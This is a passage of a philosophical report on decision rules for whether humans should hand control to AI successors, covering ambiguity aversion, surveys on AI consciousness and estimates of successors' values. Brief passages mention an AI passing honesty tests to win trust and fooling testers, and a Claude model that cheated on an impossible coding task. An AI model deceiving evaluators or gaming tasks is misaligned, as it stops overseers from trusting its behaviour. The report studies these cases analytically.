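*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* compares two attitudes that can justify focusing on the worst case. The first is ambiguity aversion, on which people who don't know the probabilities should decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is risk avoidance, on which worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Either attitude can support a moderate view that gives the worst case extra weight but still considers other outcomes. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better basis because it picks out the ethical facts that should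 matter to people who champion worst-case reasoning.

Suppose, for example, that scientists established that a handover had exactly a 0.1 chance of leading to a terrible future. Knowing the precise figure would hardly reassure people who had opposed the handover for fear of such a future, because they were worried about how bad it might be.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't even favour preventing disasters. Buchak's existential insurance makes a terrible outcome less likely, and her existential lottery ticket makes a wonderful one more likely. Suppose each changes the probability of its outcome by between 0.005 and 0.015, and that outcome differs in value from the alternative by 100. Each then adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to expected utility. A chooser with an alpha of 0.25 values each at 0.75 and would prefer a certain gain of 1 to either. So ambiguity aversion can be a reason to reject a safeguard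 whose effectiveness is uncertain.

Risk avoidance doesn't tell people which probability to use. Buchak leaves open how a group should choose when its probabilities are imprecise, but observes that if every estimate puts the chance of disaster above some threshold, precaution may be the better choice under all of them. Similarly, if the chance of a successful succession lies anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3, a chooser with r(p) = p² keeps control whichever value they use, so they don't need to pick one.

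### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Ambiguity-averse choosers can also change their plans in strange ways when they learn something. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show this using Ellsberg's urn with only the colours and numbers changed. A maxmin chooser who has picked "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" may switch to "red or yellow" after learning that the ball is not yellow.

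Under each assignment, the new probability of red is its old probability divided by the combined probability of red and black. Red's probability now ranges from 1/3, if all 60 of the other balls are black, to 1, if none are, so black's ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utility is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, so the chooser switches from the original plan to red.

Before the news, the probability of red was exactly 1/3. Now it is a range, because how strongly "not yellow" counts in favour of red depends on the unknown number of yellow balls.

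Testing AI successors could have the same effect. Suppose everyone accepts a 0.3 chance of success and the AI has an even chance of passing an honesty test, but nobody knows whether passing indicates honesty or skill at fooling testers. At one extreme, only an AI that passes could make a good future, and at the other, only an AI that fails could. After either result, the chance of success could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.6. A maxmin chooser would hand over control without the test, because the expected utility is 30, but would keep control after either result. A chooser who foresaw this would give up as much as 20 units of value to avoid the test.

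Al-Najjar and Weinstein examine several ways of dealing with such reversals and think a rational person should find each embarrassing. A chooser who doesn't foresee the switch might pay $1 for "black or yellow" when "red or yellow" is free. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow and switch to red, they have in effect paid $1 for the free bet. A chooser who foresees the switch will pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

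A chooser could also resolve to always follow the original plan, but then money already spent affects later decisions. Suppose yellow pays $100 only if the chooser has paid a fee beforehand. If the fee is $30, the best plan is to pay it and bet on black if the ball is not yellow. This is worth 36.7, compared with 33.3 for not paying and betting on red. If the fee is $40, the same plan is worth only 26.7, so the chooser doesn't pay and bets on red. On learning that the ball is not yellow, the chooser bets on black in the first case and red in the second, even though the remaining bets and the information are the same and the fee can't be recovered.

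Some economists would let the chooser discard probability assignments that upset the plan. In the urn example, this means ignoring any assignment that gave black less than a 1/6 chance at the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this changes beliefs to protect a plan, when they should change in response to facts. Other economists apply the theory only to kinds of information that cause no reversals, which leaves people without advice when they learn something like "not yellow".

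The critics' explanation is that people misapply a sensible habit. Someone offering a bet on a horse or selling a used car often knows more than the other party or can influence the odds, so it is wise to be wary. The same wariness is a mistake with an urn whose contents nobody will change.

This explanation allows for caution about succession, a topic Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't discuss. An AI that wanted control might understand its own aims better than humans do, and might behave well in tests so that humans would trust it. The odds would then depend partly on an opponent's behaviour. Humans would have good reason to be wary, but on the critics' view they should analyse the problem with game theory rather than treat caution as a matter of taste.

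The critics offer less help with choosing a probability. In *Rejoinder* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2009), they acknowledge that the standard approach, in which a person assigns one probability to each outcome, doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Someone who gives up maxmin for the critics' reasons therefore still has no basis for picking a probability such as 0.3.

### Robustness instead of aversion

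Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that economists have not shown why missing evidence makes ambiguity aversion rational. But he thinks the difficulties with learning may be real features of ambiguity that people have to get used to, and he doesn't want to give up using sets of probabilities. In his view, the rational response to ambiguity is robustness, which means that a choice should avoid arbitrariness and take proper account of every reasonable probability assignment.

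He also doubts that the set in maxmin represents what a person believes. Someone with an alpha of 0.1 and a range from 0.05 to 0.5 would make the same bets on success or failure as a maxmin chooser with a range from 0.095 to 0.455. An observer couldn't tell from their choices alone which of them had the wider range.

Nehring explains robustness with a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise has no reliable estimate of the probability that God exists. A religious life is worth 9 if God exists and −1 if not, while a secular life is worth −10 or 0. The religious life attracts him because he could gain much and lose little. Then he considers more than 20 rival gods, each of whom rewards only their own followers. Following the wrong god is worth −11. If he picked a faith at random, his expected utility would be lower than that of a secular life whichever god existed, or if none did. To prefer one particular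 faith, he would have to act as if its god had at least a 5% chance of existing and the others had less, although he has no evidence favouring any of them. He therefore chooses the secular life.

A similar argument applies to AI successors. Suppose there are 20 possible designs, at most one of which would make a very good future, and nobody has any evidence about which. For each design taken alone, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, so the mixed rule values it at 100α. A chooser with an alpha above 0.1 would therefore hand over to one of them. But a design picked at random has at most a 1 in 20 chance of success and an expected utility of at most 5, half that of Keep. To justify picking a particular design, the chooser would have to assume without evidence that its chance was above 1 in 10. The mixed rule overvalues handing over here because the optimistic estimates for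 the 20 designs can't all be true.

Robust choice has drawbacks too. Nehring allows it to depend on which other options are available, so the argument about 20 designs would not apply if engineers could build only one. He defends this by arguing that robustness concerns how well someone can justify picking an option from a particular set, not how good the option is in itself. A specific rule he proposed earlier would also settle the choice between Keep and Hand over by tossing a fair coin, because each has the higher expected utility under some reasonable assignment. Few people would want to decide the future of humanity that way, and Nehring expects the rule to prove too simple.

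### Rules that permit more than one choice

Other rules exclude options that are clearly worse and leave the rest unranked. Buchak mentions interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, which differ in what they exclude:

- **Interval dominance** excludes an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest.
- **Maximality** excludes an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every assignment.
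- **E-admissibility** excludes an option unless it has the highest expected utility, or ties for it, under at least one assignment.

If the chance of success is between 0.05 and 0.5, all of these rules permit both Keep and Hand over, because the two options tie at 0.1, which lies inside the range. The rules differ on some other options, such as a wasteful handover that is worth 1 less than Hand over whatever happens. Its expected utility runs from 4 to 49, so interval dominance permits it, but maximality excludes it because Hand over is always better.

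Suppose a half-measure is worth 54 if the successors would make a very good future and 4 if they would not. Its expected utility is higher than Keep's if the chance of success is above 0.12, and higher than Hand over's if the chance is below 0.08. Maximality permits the half-measure because neither Keep nor Hand over is better under every probability assignment, but E-admissibility excludes it because at least one of them is better under each assignment.

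None of these rules requires people to act as if they knew the probabilities, and a chooser who updates every probability assignment has no ranking that news from the urn could reverse. But a group that relied on these rules would need some other reason to choose between Keep and Hand over. Without one, it might continue what it was already doing, which for now means keeping control.

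## Uncertainty about successors' consciousness and values

The last few examples used ranges such as 0.05 to 0.5 for the chance that a handover succeeds. To choose less arbitrary ranges, a decision-maker has to ask what success requires. If an AI-led future gets its value from the successors' own lives, the successors must be conscious and their aims must be worth achieving. Each probability assignment in the credal set therefore needs a chance of consciousness and a chance of good values. Researchers have published many estimates of the chance of consciousness but very few of the chance of good values.

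### What experts expect

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 60% for 2034 and from 30% to 95% for 2100. The median chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience was 10%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 50% or more.

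Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI policy, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. Their median estimates were 90% that conscious computer systems are possible in principle, 73% that someone will eventually create one and 50% that this will happen by 2050. The median estimate that it will happen by 2040 was 50% among experts on AI research and policy, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

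Neither survey asked whether the AIs that take control would be conscious, which is what a chooser needs to know. A forecast that at least one conscious AI will exist by 2100 could be right even if the AIs that took control felt nothing. In the second survey, 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI could match humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, so machines might be able to run the world before any of them are conscious. On the other hand, some participants lowered their forecasts because a catastrophe might prevent digital minds from existing. An estimate that assumes the handover has happened can exclude many of those catastrophes, which would raise it.

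### Scoring machines against theories of consciousness

Some researchers instead ask what each scientific theory of consciousness requires and check whether a given system has it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this in a 2023 report and again in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), deriving fourteen indicators from leading theories such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a central store broadcasts it to many specialised processes. According to the 2026 review *The state of AI consciousness research*, they concluded both times that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but that engineers could probably build a system with many of the indicators. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The New AI Consciousness Paper* that for every theory they discuss, they could name an existing or near-future design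 that meets its requirements.

The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses this kind of evidence to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 "stances", which include formal theories and looser views, such as the view that anything that seems like a person is probably conscious. Each stance treats some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, as evidence. Experts estimated whether AI systems had each of 206 more specific properties that point to those features. The model starts with a one-in-six chance that a system is conscious and updates it separately under each stance.

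| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | All stances pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2024 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

For language models, the lowest results came from stances that emphasise biology or electromagnetic fields, and the highest from one that emphasises cognitive complexity.

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse 8% as the chance that these language models were conscious, mainly because it depends so much on the prior probability of one in six. They calculate that the evidence is about 0.43 times as likely if the models are conscious as if they are not. With that ratio, a prior of 0.1 falls to about 0.05 and a prior of 0.9 falls to about 0.79. The figures also describe systems from 2024, and any successors would be far more advanced.

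Butlin and Cameron Berg are preparing an automated version of the indicator method, in which AI models score systems without being given the systems' names. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, a coding agent similar to Anthropic's Claude Code scores only a little below fish and bees. The scores measure whether a system has the properties described in theories of consciousness, and those theories could all be wrong.

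### A range or an average

The pooled figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of consciousness, because the theories differ on what counts as evidence. Living neurons matter a great deal on some theories and are incidental on others. An experiment on an AI can therefore raise the probability of consciousness under one theory and leave it unchanged under another, and more experiments of the same kind won't necessarily bring those probabilities closer together.

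An average also requires a weight for each theory. Shiller and colleagues asked 13 specialists how plausible they found the stances, and the answers varied widely. Weighting by the average ratings gave 0.08, the same as equal weights, but averaging the ratings partly cancels out conflicting opinions. A specialist who trusted only the biological stance would get 0.02. The list of theories is also incomplete. The team considered reserving some weight for a theory that nobody has thought of yet, but they had no idea how much to reserve or what the theory would predict. According to a comment on *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, people usually give every theory at least a tenth of an equal share, so a theory could get that much weight just by being on the list.

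One argument for averaging is that if someone assigns a probability to each theory, and each theory implies a chance that the successors are conscious, then by the laws of probability the overall chance must be the weighted average. Refusing to average means refusing to say how plausible the theories are, but people have opinions about that. The specialists, for example, gave the biological stance about three times the weight of the one based on electromagnetic fields. If the credal set contained one entry for each theory, the least plausible theory could determine what a maxmin chooser does.

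A better approach is to build the credal set from different weightings of the theories. Suppose there were only two theories, which put the chance of consciousness at 0.02 and 0.57, and reasonable people gave the second a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance of consciousness would then range from 0.13 to 0.46. No single theory can determine the decision on its own, but a range remains because the evidence does not settle the weights.

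### Whether successors' aims would be worth achieving

Estimates of successors' values are much rougher. Caviola and Saad asked whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall ten years after the first one appeared. About 20% of those who answered expected more bad than good, while the median answer was slightly positive. Optimists thought designers might build digital minds to be happy, or the minds could modify themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists feared that people would use them as tools, or that training would be painful. These answers bear only indirectly on succession, since humans might still be in control then and responsible for much of the suffering.

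Bentham's Bulldog is more directly optimistic about AI values, and thinks today's systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude were coherent enough to be president, Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes a more pessimistic view in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023). On this view, the alternatives to building on human values are to leave the future to indifferent nature or to the values of some successor species, and neither inspires much confidence. Human values are no doubt badly mistaken too, but they might be the best starting point for finding better ones.

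These views partly answer different questions. Good behaviour by current AIs is evidence for the optimist's view. Someone with the view Mogensen describes would also want to know how the successors' values developed from ours. On that view, even very alien descendants could be acceptable if they had become alien for good reasons.

### Combining the two chances

Let c be the chance that the successors are conscious, and let g be the chance that their values are good if they are conscious. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any c from 0.1 to 0.9 and any g from 0.2 to 0.8. Conscious successors with good values make the future worth 100. Successors that aren't conscious leave it empty, assuming they don't look after other beings who can feel. Keep is still worth 10.

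What conscious successors with bad values would do makes a large difference. They might simply waste the future, leaving it with a value of 0. The expected utility of Hand over is then 100cg. Or they might suffer, so that the future is worth −50. In that case, the expected utility is

$$c\,[100g - 50(1-g)] = c(150g - 50)$$

Both formulas reach their highest and lowest values at the ends of the ranges:

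| Chance of consciousness (c) | Chance of good values (g) | Bad values waste the future | Bad values lead to suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | −18 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 | 63 |

A maxmin chooser, who picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, keeps control in both versions. Someone who set both probabilities at 0.5 would hand over control in both, because the expected utility of doing so would be 25 in the first version and 12.5 in the second.

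Suppose scientists prove that the successors are conscious, so that c is 1. If bad values only waste the future, the lowest expected utility rises from 2 to 20 and the maxmin chooser hands over. If bad values lead to suffering, the lowest expected utility falls from −18 to −20, so the maxmin chooser rates the handover lower than before, even though the highest expected utility rises from 63 to 70. Proof that the successors are not conscious would make the chooser rate it higher, because the lowest expected utility would rise to 0.

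If g is below one third, conscious successors are worse on average than unconscious ones, so anyone who maximises expected utility would also treat proof of consciousness as bad news. Rees's condition that the machines be conscious is therefore not enough to make a handover attractive. But the maxmin chooser reacts as if g were 0.2, even though 0.8 fits the evidence equally well. Under the mixed rule, which gives the highest expected utility a weight of alpha, proof of consciousness is bad news only if alpha is below about 0.22.

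The order in which evidence arrives also matters. If researchers first establish that g is at least 0.5, the lowest expected utility in the suffering version becomes 2.5, and it now occurs at the lowest c instead of the highest. Proof of consciousness would then raise the minimum to 25, and the maxmin chooser would hand over the future. A cautious civilisation that fears suffering successors would therefore do well to study their values before their consciousness.

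### When consciousness and values are linked

The example allows any c to go with any g, but the two may be connected. A being that knows what pain is like might care more about the pain of others. Many people also seem to think that moral competence requires experience. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 61% of the American public thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human at judging fairly, and 68% thought it would need it to match one as a therapist. Among AI researchers, the figures were 33% and 43%.

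Consciousness could also make good values less likely. As *The state of AI consciousness research* points out, a system that people train by making it suffer has more reason to revolt. In the same survey, 46% of researchers agreed that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, and 25% disagreed. They were split on whether such AIs could behave more morally towards humanity (31% agreed and 34% disagreed). An AI can be dangerous to humans without having bad values, and these answers give little support to any particular link between c and g.

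The link between c and g greatly affects the result. Suppose that in the suffering version the only credible assignments lie on a straight line from c = 0.1 and g = 0.2 to c = 0.9 and g = 0.8, so that the two chances rise together. The lowest expected utility is then about −2 instead of −18, because the set no longer contains assignments on which successors are both very probably conscious and very probably bad. If g instead falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as c rises, the lowest value is still −18, but the highest drops from 63 to about 15. Under the mixed rule, a chooser would need an alpha above about 0.19 to hand over in the first case and above about 0.86 in the second, even though c and g have the same ranges in both.

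### Who decides how wide the ranges are

The theory of maxmin doesn't fix the limits of a credal set, and the choice can depend on where we set them. Suppose we use the survey answers for 2100 as a stand-in for c, and g is at least 0.35. If we count only the middle half of researchers, c is at least 0.3, so the lowest expected utility in the wasteful version is 10.5 and a maxmin chooser hands over control. If we also include researchers in the most pessimistic quarter who said 10%, the lowest expected utility falls to 3.5 and the chooser keeps control.

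People disagree about whose opinion should count. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about three quarters of AI researchers rated the expertise of technical AI researchers, and of neuroscientists and psychologists, as very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI has experiences. The figure was 58% for philosophers of mind and 23% for policymakers. Outside researchers can't closely inspect the latest models, so the people with the best access to the evidence often work for companies with a stake in the answer.

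A serious objection to this flexibility is that wide enough ranges let a person justify whatever they already wanted to do. An opponent of succession can lower the bottom of either range until maxmin favours Keep. A supporter can likewise lower the bottom of the range for the human future. If that future's expected utility could be as low as −25, perhaps because humans might mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds, then Keep's minimum is below Hand over's −18 and a maxmin chooser gives up control. Rules such as maximality don't favour either side, but with wide ranges they permit almost everything.

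Someone who wants a particular answer can pick a convenient point as easily as a convenient range, and a point hides the disagreement, so this objection doesn't show that a single number would be better. To address the objection, people should agree on how to set the range's limits before they calculate what follows, and apply the same standard to both options. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues proposed norms in July 2026 that would help, including transparent methods and assessments informed by researchers independent of AI companies.

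People can also state what would change the decision instead of fixing the limits. In the wasteful version, a maxmin chooser hands over if the lowest c multiplied by the lowest g is more than 0.1. In the suffering version, g must be above 0.4 even if the successors are certainly conscious. Two people who can't agree on a range might still agree on whether the evidence falls above or below such a threshold.

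### What evidence could narrow the ranges

If bad values only waste the future, a maxmin chooser needs evidence that raises the bottom of the range for c, and experiments on machines may not provide much. *The state of AI consciousness research* acknowledges that almost all this research assumes computational functionalism, the view that a state is conscious because of its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept every experimental result and still keep c near zero.

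Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology might be persuaded otherwise by an argument that participants gave Caviola and Saad. In this thought experiment, a brain's parts are gradually replaced with artificial ones while it continues to function as before. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to fade or disappear without any change in how the brain worked, which supporters of the argument find implausible. Implying that humans probably aren't conscious also counts against a theory, although the low human scores in the Digital Consciousness Model may just mean that the model lacks good indicators for some stances.

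Experiments are more informative for people who accept functionalism. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude for the concepts it was about to put into words and found that they behaved like a global workspace. When they disabled this workspace while Claude was vividly describing experiences in the first person, the writing became flat and mechanical. The same happened when Claude described another character's experiences, so the effect may reflect a style of language more than Claude's own mind. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on this work, explains that global workspace theory also requires a kind of internal self-report, which need not affect outward behaviour. Scientists developed such requirements for human brains, so how strictly to apply them to machines is a matter of judgement.

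Models' own statements about their consciousness are harder to use as evidence. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) put about 50 questions on consciousness to models from three families and used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to check whether the answers were truthful. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. But Berg and colleagues got a different result when they adjusted features linked to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model claimed to have experiences in 96% of its responses when they suppressed those features and in 16% when they amplified them. Training could produce either answer, since models learn from people who constantly talk about their experiences, and developers often train models to deny having any.

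Evidence about successors' values is also incomplete. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and building benchmarks to test this. Such tests could show that an AI reasons well about what is good, but the AI might still not act on its conclusions.

Evidence from inside the models might help with that. Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents desperation. It grew stronger as the model worked on an impossible coding task and peaked when the model decided to cheat. Amplifying the pattern made cheating more common, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text. Methods like this could detect motives that good behaviour hides. But predicting that a model will cheat on a coding task is much easier than predicting what its successors would do with a galaxy when nobody could correct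 them, so the range for g is likely to stay wide.

### Doubt about what counts as value

This report has so far assumed that successors that feel nothing would leave the future empty of value, but some philosophers would disagree. Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being matters morally if and only if it can have good or bad feelings. Some think consciousness is enough without such feelings, and others think preferences could matter even in a being with no experiences. On the last view, successors that feel nothing but get what they want might make for a very good future.

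A chooser could add this doubt to the credal set. Let m be the probability that preferences without experience matter as much as conscious lives do. This changes c in both formulas to c + (1 − c)m, the probability that the successors matter morally. Adding a moral view to the set can lower an option's minimum expected utility but cannot raise it. If m could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimum in the wasteful version is still 2, because the set still includes the view that only conscious beings matter. In the suffering version, if frustrated preferences are as bad as suffering, the minimum falls from −18 to −20, as it did when scientists proved that the successors were conscious.

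There are good reasons to keep moral doubt separate. An experiment might change c, but it is hard to imagine one that would change m. Moral theories may also lack a common scale. A totalist might value a future full of barely good lives at 100, while a critical-level theorist values it at −30. Unless a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, there is no particular reason to treat −30 as the worst case.

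But g already includes moral uncertainty, because whether values are good depends on the moral standard used. A totalist would say that successors who created those barely good lives had good values, while a critical-level theorist would say they had bad ones. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 could therefore reflect uncertainty about what the successors would do, uncertainty about whether it would be good, or both. It would be clearer to estimate a separate range under each moral view and then decide how to combine the results.

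Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AIs should act as if a parliament of moral theories were in charge, with seats allocated according to what humans would believe after ideal reflection. In one illustration, totalists have 50% of the seats, person-affecting views 30% and critical-level theories 20%. Humans could use the same method to decide whether to hand over the future at all. Delegates for a theory on which succession is a disaster could then bargain for safeguards, without having the veto that maxmin would give them. But someone would have to estimate the seat shares, and people agree no more about those than about the weights for theories of consciousness.

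## Diminishing or bounded value as a separate reason for caution

People who agree on which successors would matter, and on how likely a handover is to succeed, can still disagree about how much better a much larger future would be. So far, the 10 and the 100 in the standard example have measured value. Suppose they instead measure the amount of something good, such as happy lives. A successful handover then leads to ten times as many happy lives as human control. If value is concave, meaning each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, the larger future is less than ten times as good, and even someone who maximises expected utility might keep control.

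### Ten times larger but only three times better

If value is the square root of the number of lives, a simple concave function, Keep is worth √10, or about 3.16, and a successful handover is worth √100, or 10. With a 0.3 chance of success, Hand over has an expected value of 3.00, so Keep is slightly better. This chooser requires a chance of success of about 0.32 to hand over, compared with 0.1 for someone who thinks ten times as many lives are ten times as good.

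A risk-avoidant chooser with r(p) = p² also requires a probability of 0.32, because when failure is worth nothing, p² × 100 > 10 is equivalent to p × √100 > √10. In general, raising the probability to the power k has the same effect on this choice as raising the amounts to the power 1/k. An observer who saw someone refuse the standard bet therefore couldn't tell whether the reason was risk avoidance or diminishing value.

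The reasons still differ, because concave value is a claim about what is good and applies even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose humanity could be sure of making its future ten times larger, but only by committing a serious injustice. Someone with square-root value thinks the larger future is 3.16 times as good. Someone who is only risk-averse may think it is ten times as good, and so has more reason to accept the injustice. A critic can also ask why the ten-billionth happy life should matter less than the first, and a defender of concave value can't answer by appealing to a dislike of risk.

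The square-root chooser maximises expected utility, so they can't have the Allais preferences and will never pay to avoid free information. For anyone who finds concave value believable, it is therefore a less troublesome basis for caution than a risk function. But it doesn't remove the need for a safe alternative. If the human future is equally likely to contain 2 or 18, and a successful handover is equally likely to contain 50 or 150, the square-root chooser values Keep at 2.83 and Hand over at 2.90, and so gives up control.

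Beckstead and Thomas describe a position that combines the two ideas. An expected utility theorist can accept that value is proportional to the number of happy lives, yet use a utility function that rises more slowly than value. The calculation is the same as if value itself were concave, but the reason for it is an attitude to risk.

### A ceiling on value

Square-root value rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. A bounded function does, for example:

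$$f(v) = \frac{v}{v+s}$$

Here v is the amount of good in a future, and s is the amount whose value is 1/2. The value of that good can approach 1 but never reach it. The table compares two choices of s with the earlier functions.

| Value of an amount v | Keep | Hand over | Chance of success needed for a prize of 100 | Chance needed for an unlimited prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10 | 30 | 0.10 | Any above 0 |
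| √v | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.32 | Any above 0 |
| v/(v + 10) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| v/(v + 1,000) | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Value has a ceiling in both of the last two rows, but only the chooser with s = 10 keeps control. With s = 10, the human future reaches half of the ceiling, so even the best successors could only double its value. With s = 1,000, the human future reaches just 1% of the ceiling. A future ten times larger is then about nine times as good, and the chooser acts almost as if there were no ceiling. The choice changes at s = 35, where Keep reaches about 22% of the ceiling. A ceiling is therefore a reason for caution only if a human-led future already comes fairly near it.

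A ceiling on value also limits how much risk any prize can justify. If Keep is worth half the ceiling, no successor civilisation, however good, justifies a chance of failure above one half. Square-root value and the risk function p² set no such limit, because under either one a large enough prize can justify any chance of failure short of certainty.

### How close humans come to the ceiling

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an unguided human future would have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. Someone who accepts that guess places human control near the bottom of the value scale, so an upper bound on value won't help them argue against handing the future to AI. They also can't apply a concave function to the 1%, because it is already a guess about value, not the number of lives.

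Other people think a good human future would be much closer to the best possible one. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, with peace, thriving science and very little animal suffering. By ordinary moral intuition, this utopia has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

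That intuition supports keeping control less than it first appears to. For someone who maximises expected value, it implies only that the best future is at most 1,000 times as good as the utopia. The best future could still be 100 times as good, which would easily justify a handover with a 0.3 chance of success. Humans might also fall far short of the utopia if they stay in control.

MacAskill and Assadi discuss bounded value because it might support a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good, impartially considered, should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes sense if likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. That could be the case if value has a low upper bound, because a wide variety of surviving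 civilisations would come close to the bound, and the only other likely outcome would be an early end to civilisation.

They don't analyse succession as a gamble of this kind, but if the same were true of it, human control and successful successors would both be nearly as good as possible. The chooser would then only have to compare how likely each option was to fail. In the standard example the safer option is Keep, which can't fail, but it would be succession if humans were more likely than AI to destroy everything of value.

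MacAskill and Assadi object that the ceiling on value would have to lie in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, surviving civilisations could still differ greatly in value. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, a long future would add little, and longtermists lose their reason for caring so much about survival. People who oppose succession in order to protect a vast human future therefore can't accept a ceiling that low, though other opponents of succession can.

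People who are unsure whether value is bounded also need a common scale to average the two views. Suppose someone gives equal credence to linear value and to the bounded function with s = 10. If the views agree about how much the first few happy lives are worth, Hand over has the higher average, 16.4 to 7.5. If they instead agree about how much a successful handover is worth, Keep has the higher average, 32.5 to 30. Philosophers haven't settled which comparison is right, or whether such comparisons mean anything. MacAskill and Assadi consider several methods, and on none of them are the best futures worth more if value has a reasonable ceiling than if it has none.

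### Longer lives

Two recent models apply concave value to the decision to build very powerful AI, which is a similar gamble to handing it the future, though not the same decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades.

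In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If every year of life counts equally, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of failure, x, satisfies

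$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%, but this depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, and he allows extra years to have diminishing value. His utility function is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

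where x is now the number of years, adjusted for quality and discounted over time, and γ measures curvature. His main value for γ is 0.26, from research on how people value length of life. With this curvature, twice as many years are about 1.67 times as good. A person would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept if the chance of doubling it rose to just over 60%.

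Diminishing value lengthens the best delay but reduces the accepted risk only moderately. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good, people discount the future by 3% a year, and a starting risk of 50% falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formulas then give a best delay of about 6.7 years without diminishing value and 8.4 years with it. The longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

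The same curvature would not change the choice in the standard example either. It raises the required chance of success from 0.10 to 0.18, so someone who puts the chance at 0.3 still hands over control. But a person can have concave values and also be risk-avoidant. The risk function p^1.5 alone raises the required chance to 0.22, and the two together raise it to 0.32, so someone who puts the chance at 0.3 would keep control.

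Bostrom also considers a much sharper limit, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. People who held it would want to wait significantly longer before launching superintelligence. He suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age currently brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value more time highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for perfect health, most of them, over two thirds, would part with no more than a month.

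The restriction to existing people affects the results more than the curvature does. In Bostrom's model, the launch would be a failure if superintelligence killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of its own, and a success if it gave everyone alive 1,400 happy years and then left the universe empty. Someone concerned with the whole long-term future would reverse both judgements.

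In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this restriction because many people, including him, care about future generations, while the model counts people's well-being and leaves out most of their other preferences. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also accuses Bostrom of making criticism too easy to deflect, since Bostrom can say he only calculated what one moral perspective implies.

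Bostrom states the restriction and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But his comparison with surgery is misleading if other people's interests count, because a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't risk the existence of everyone who might live later.

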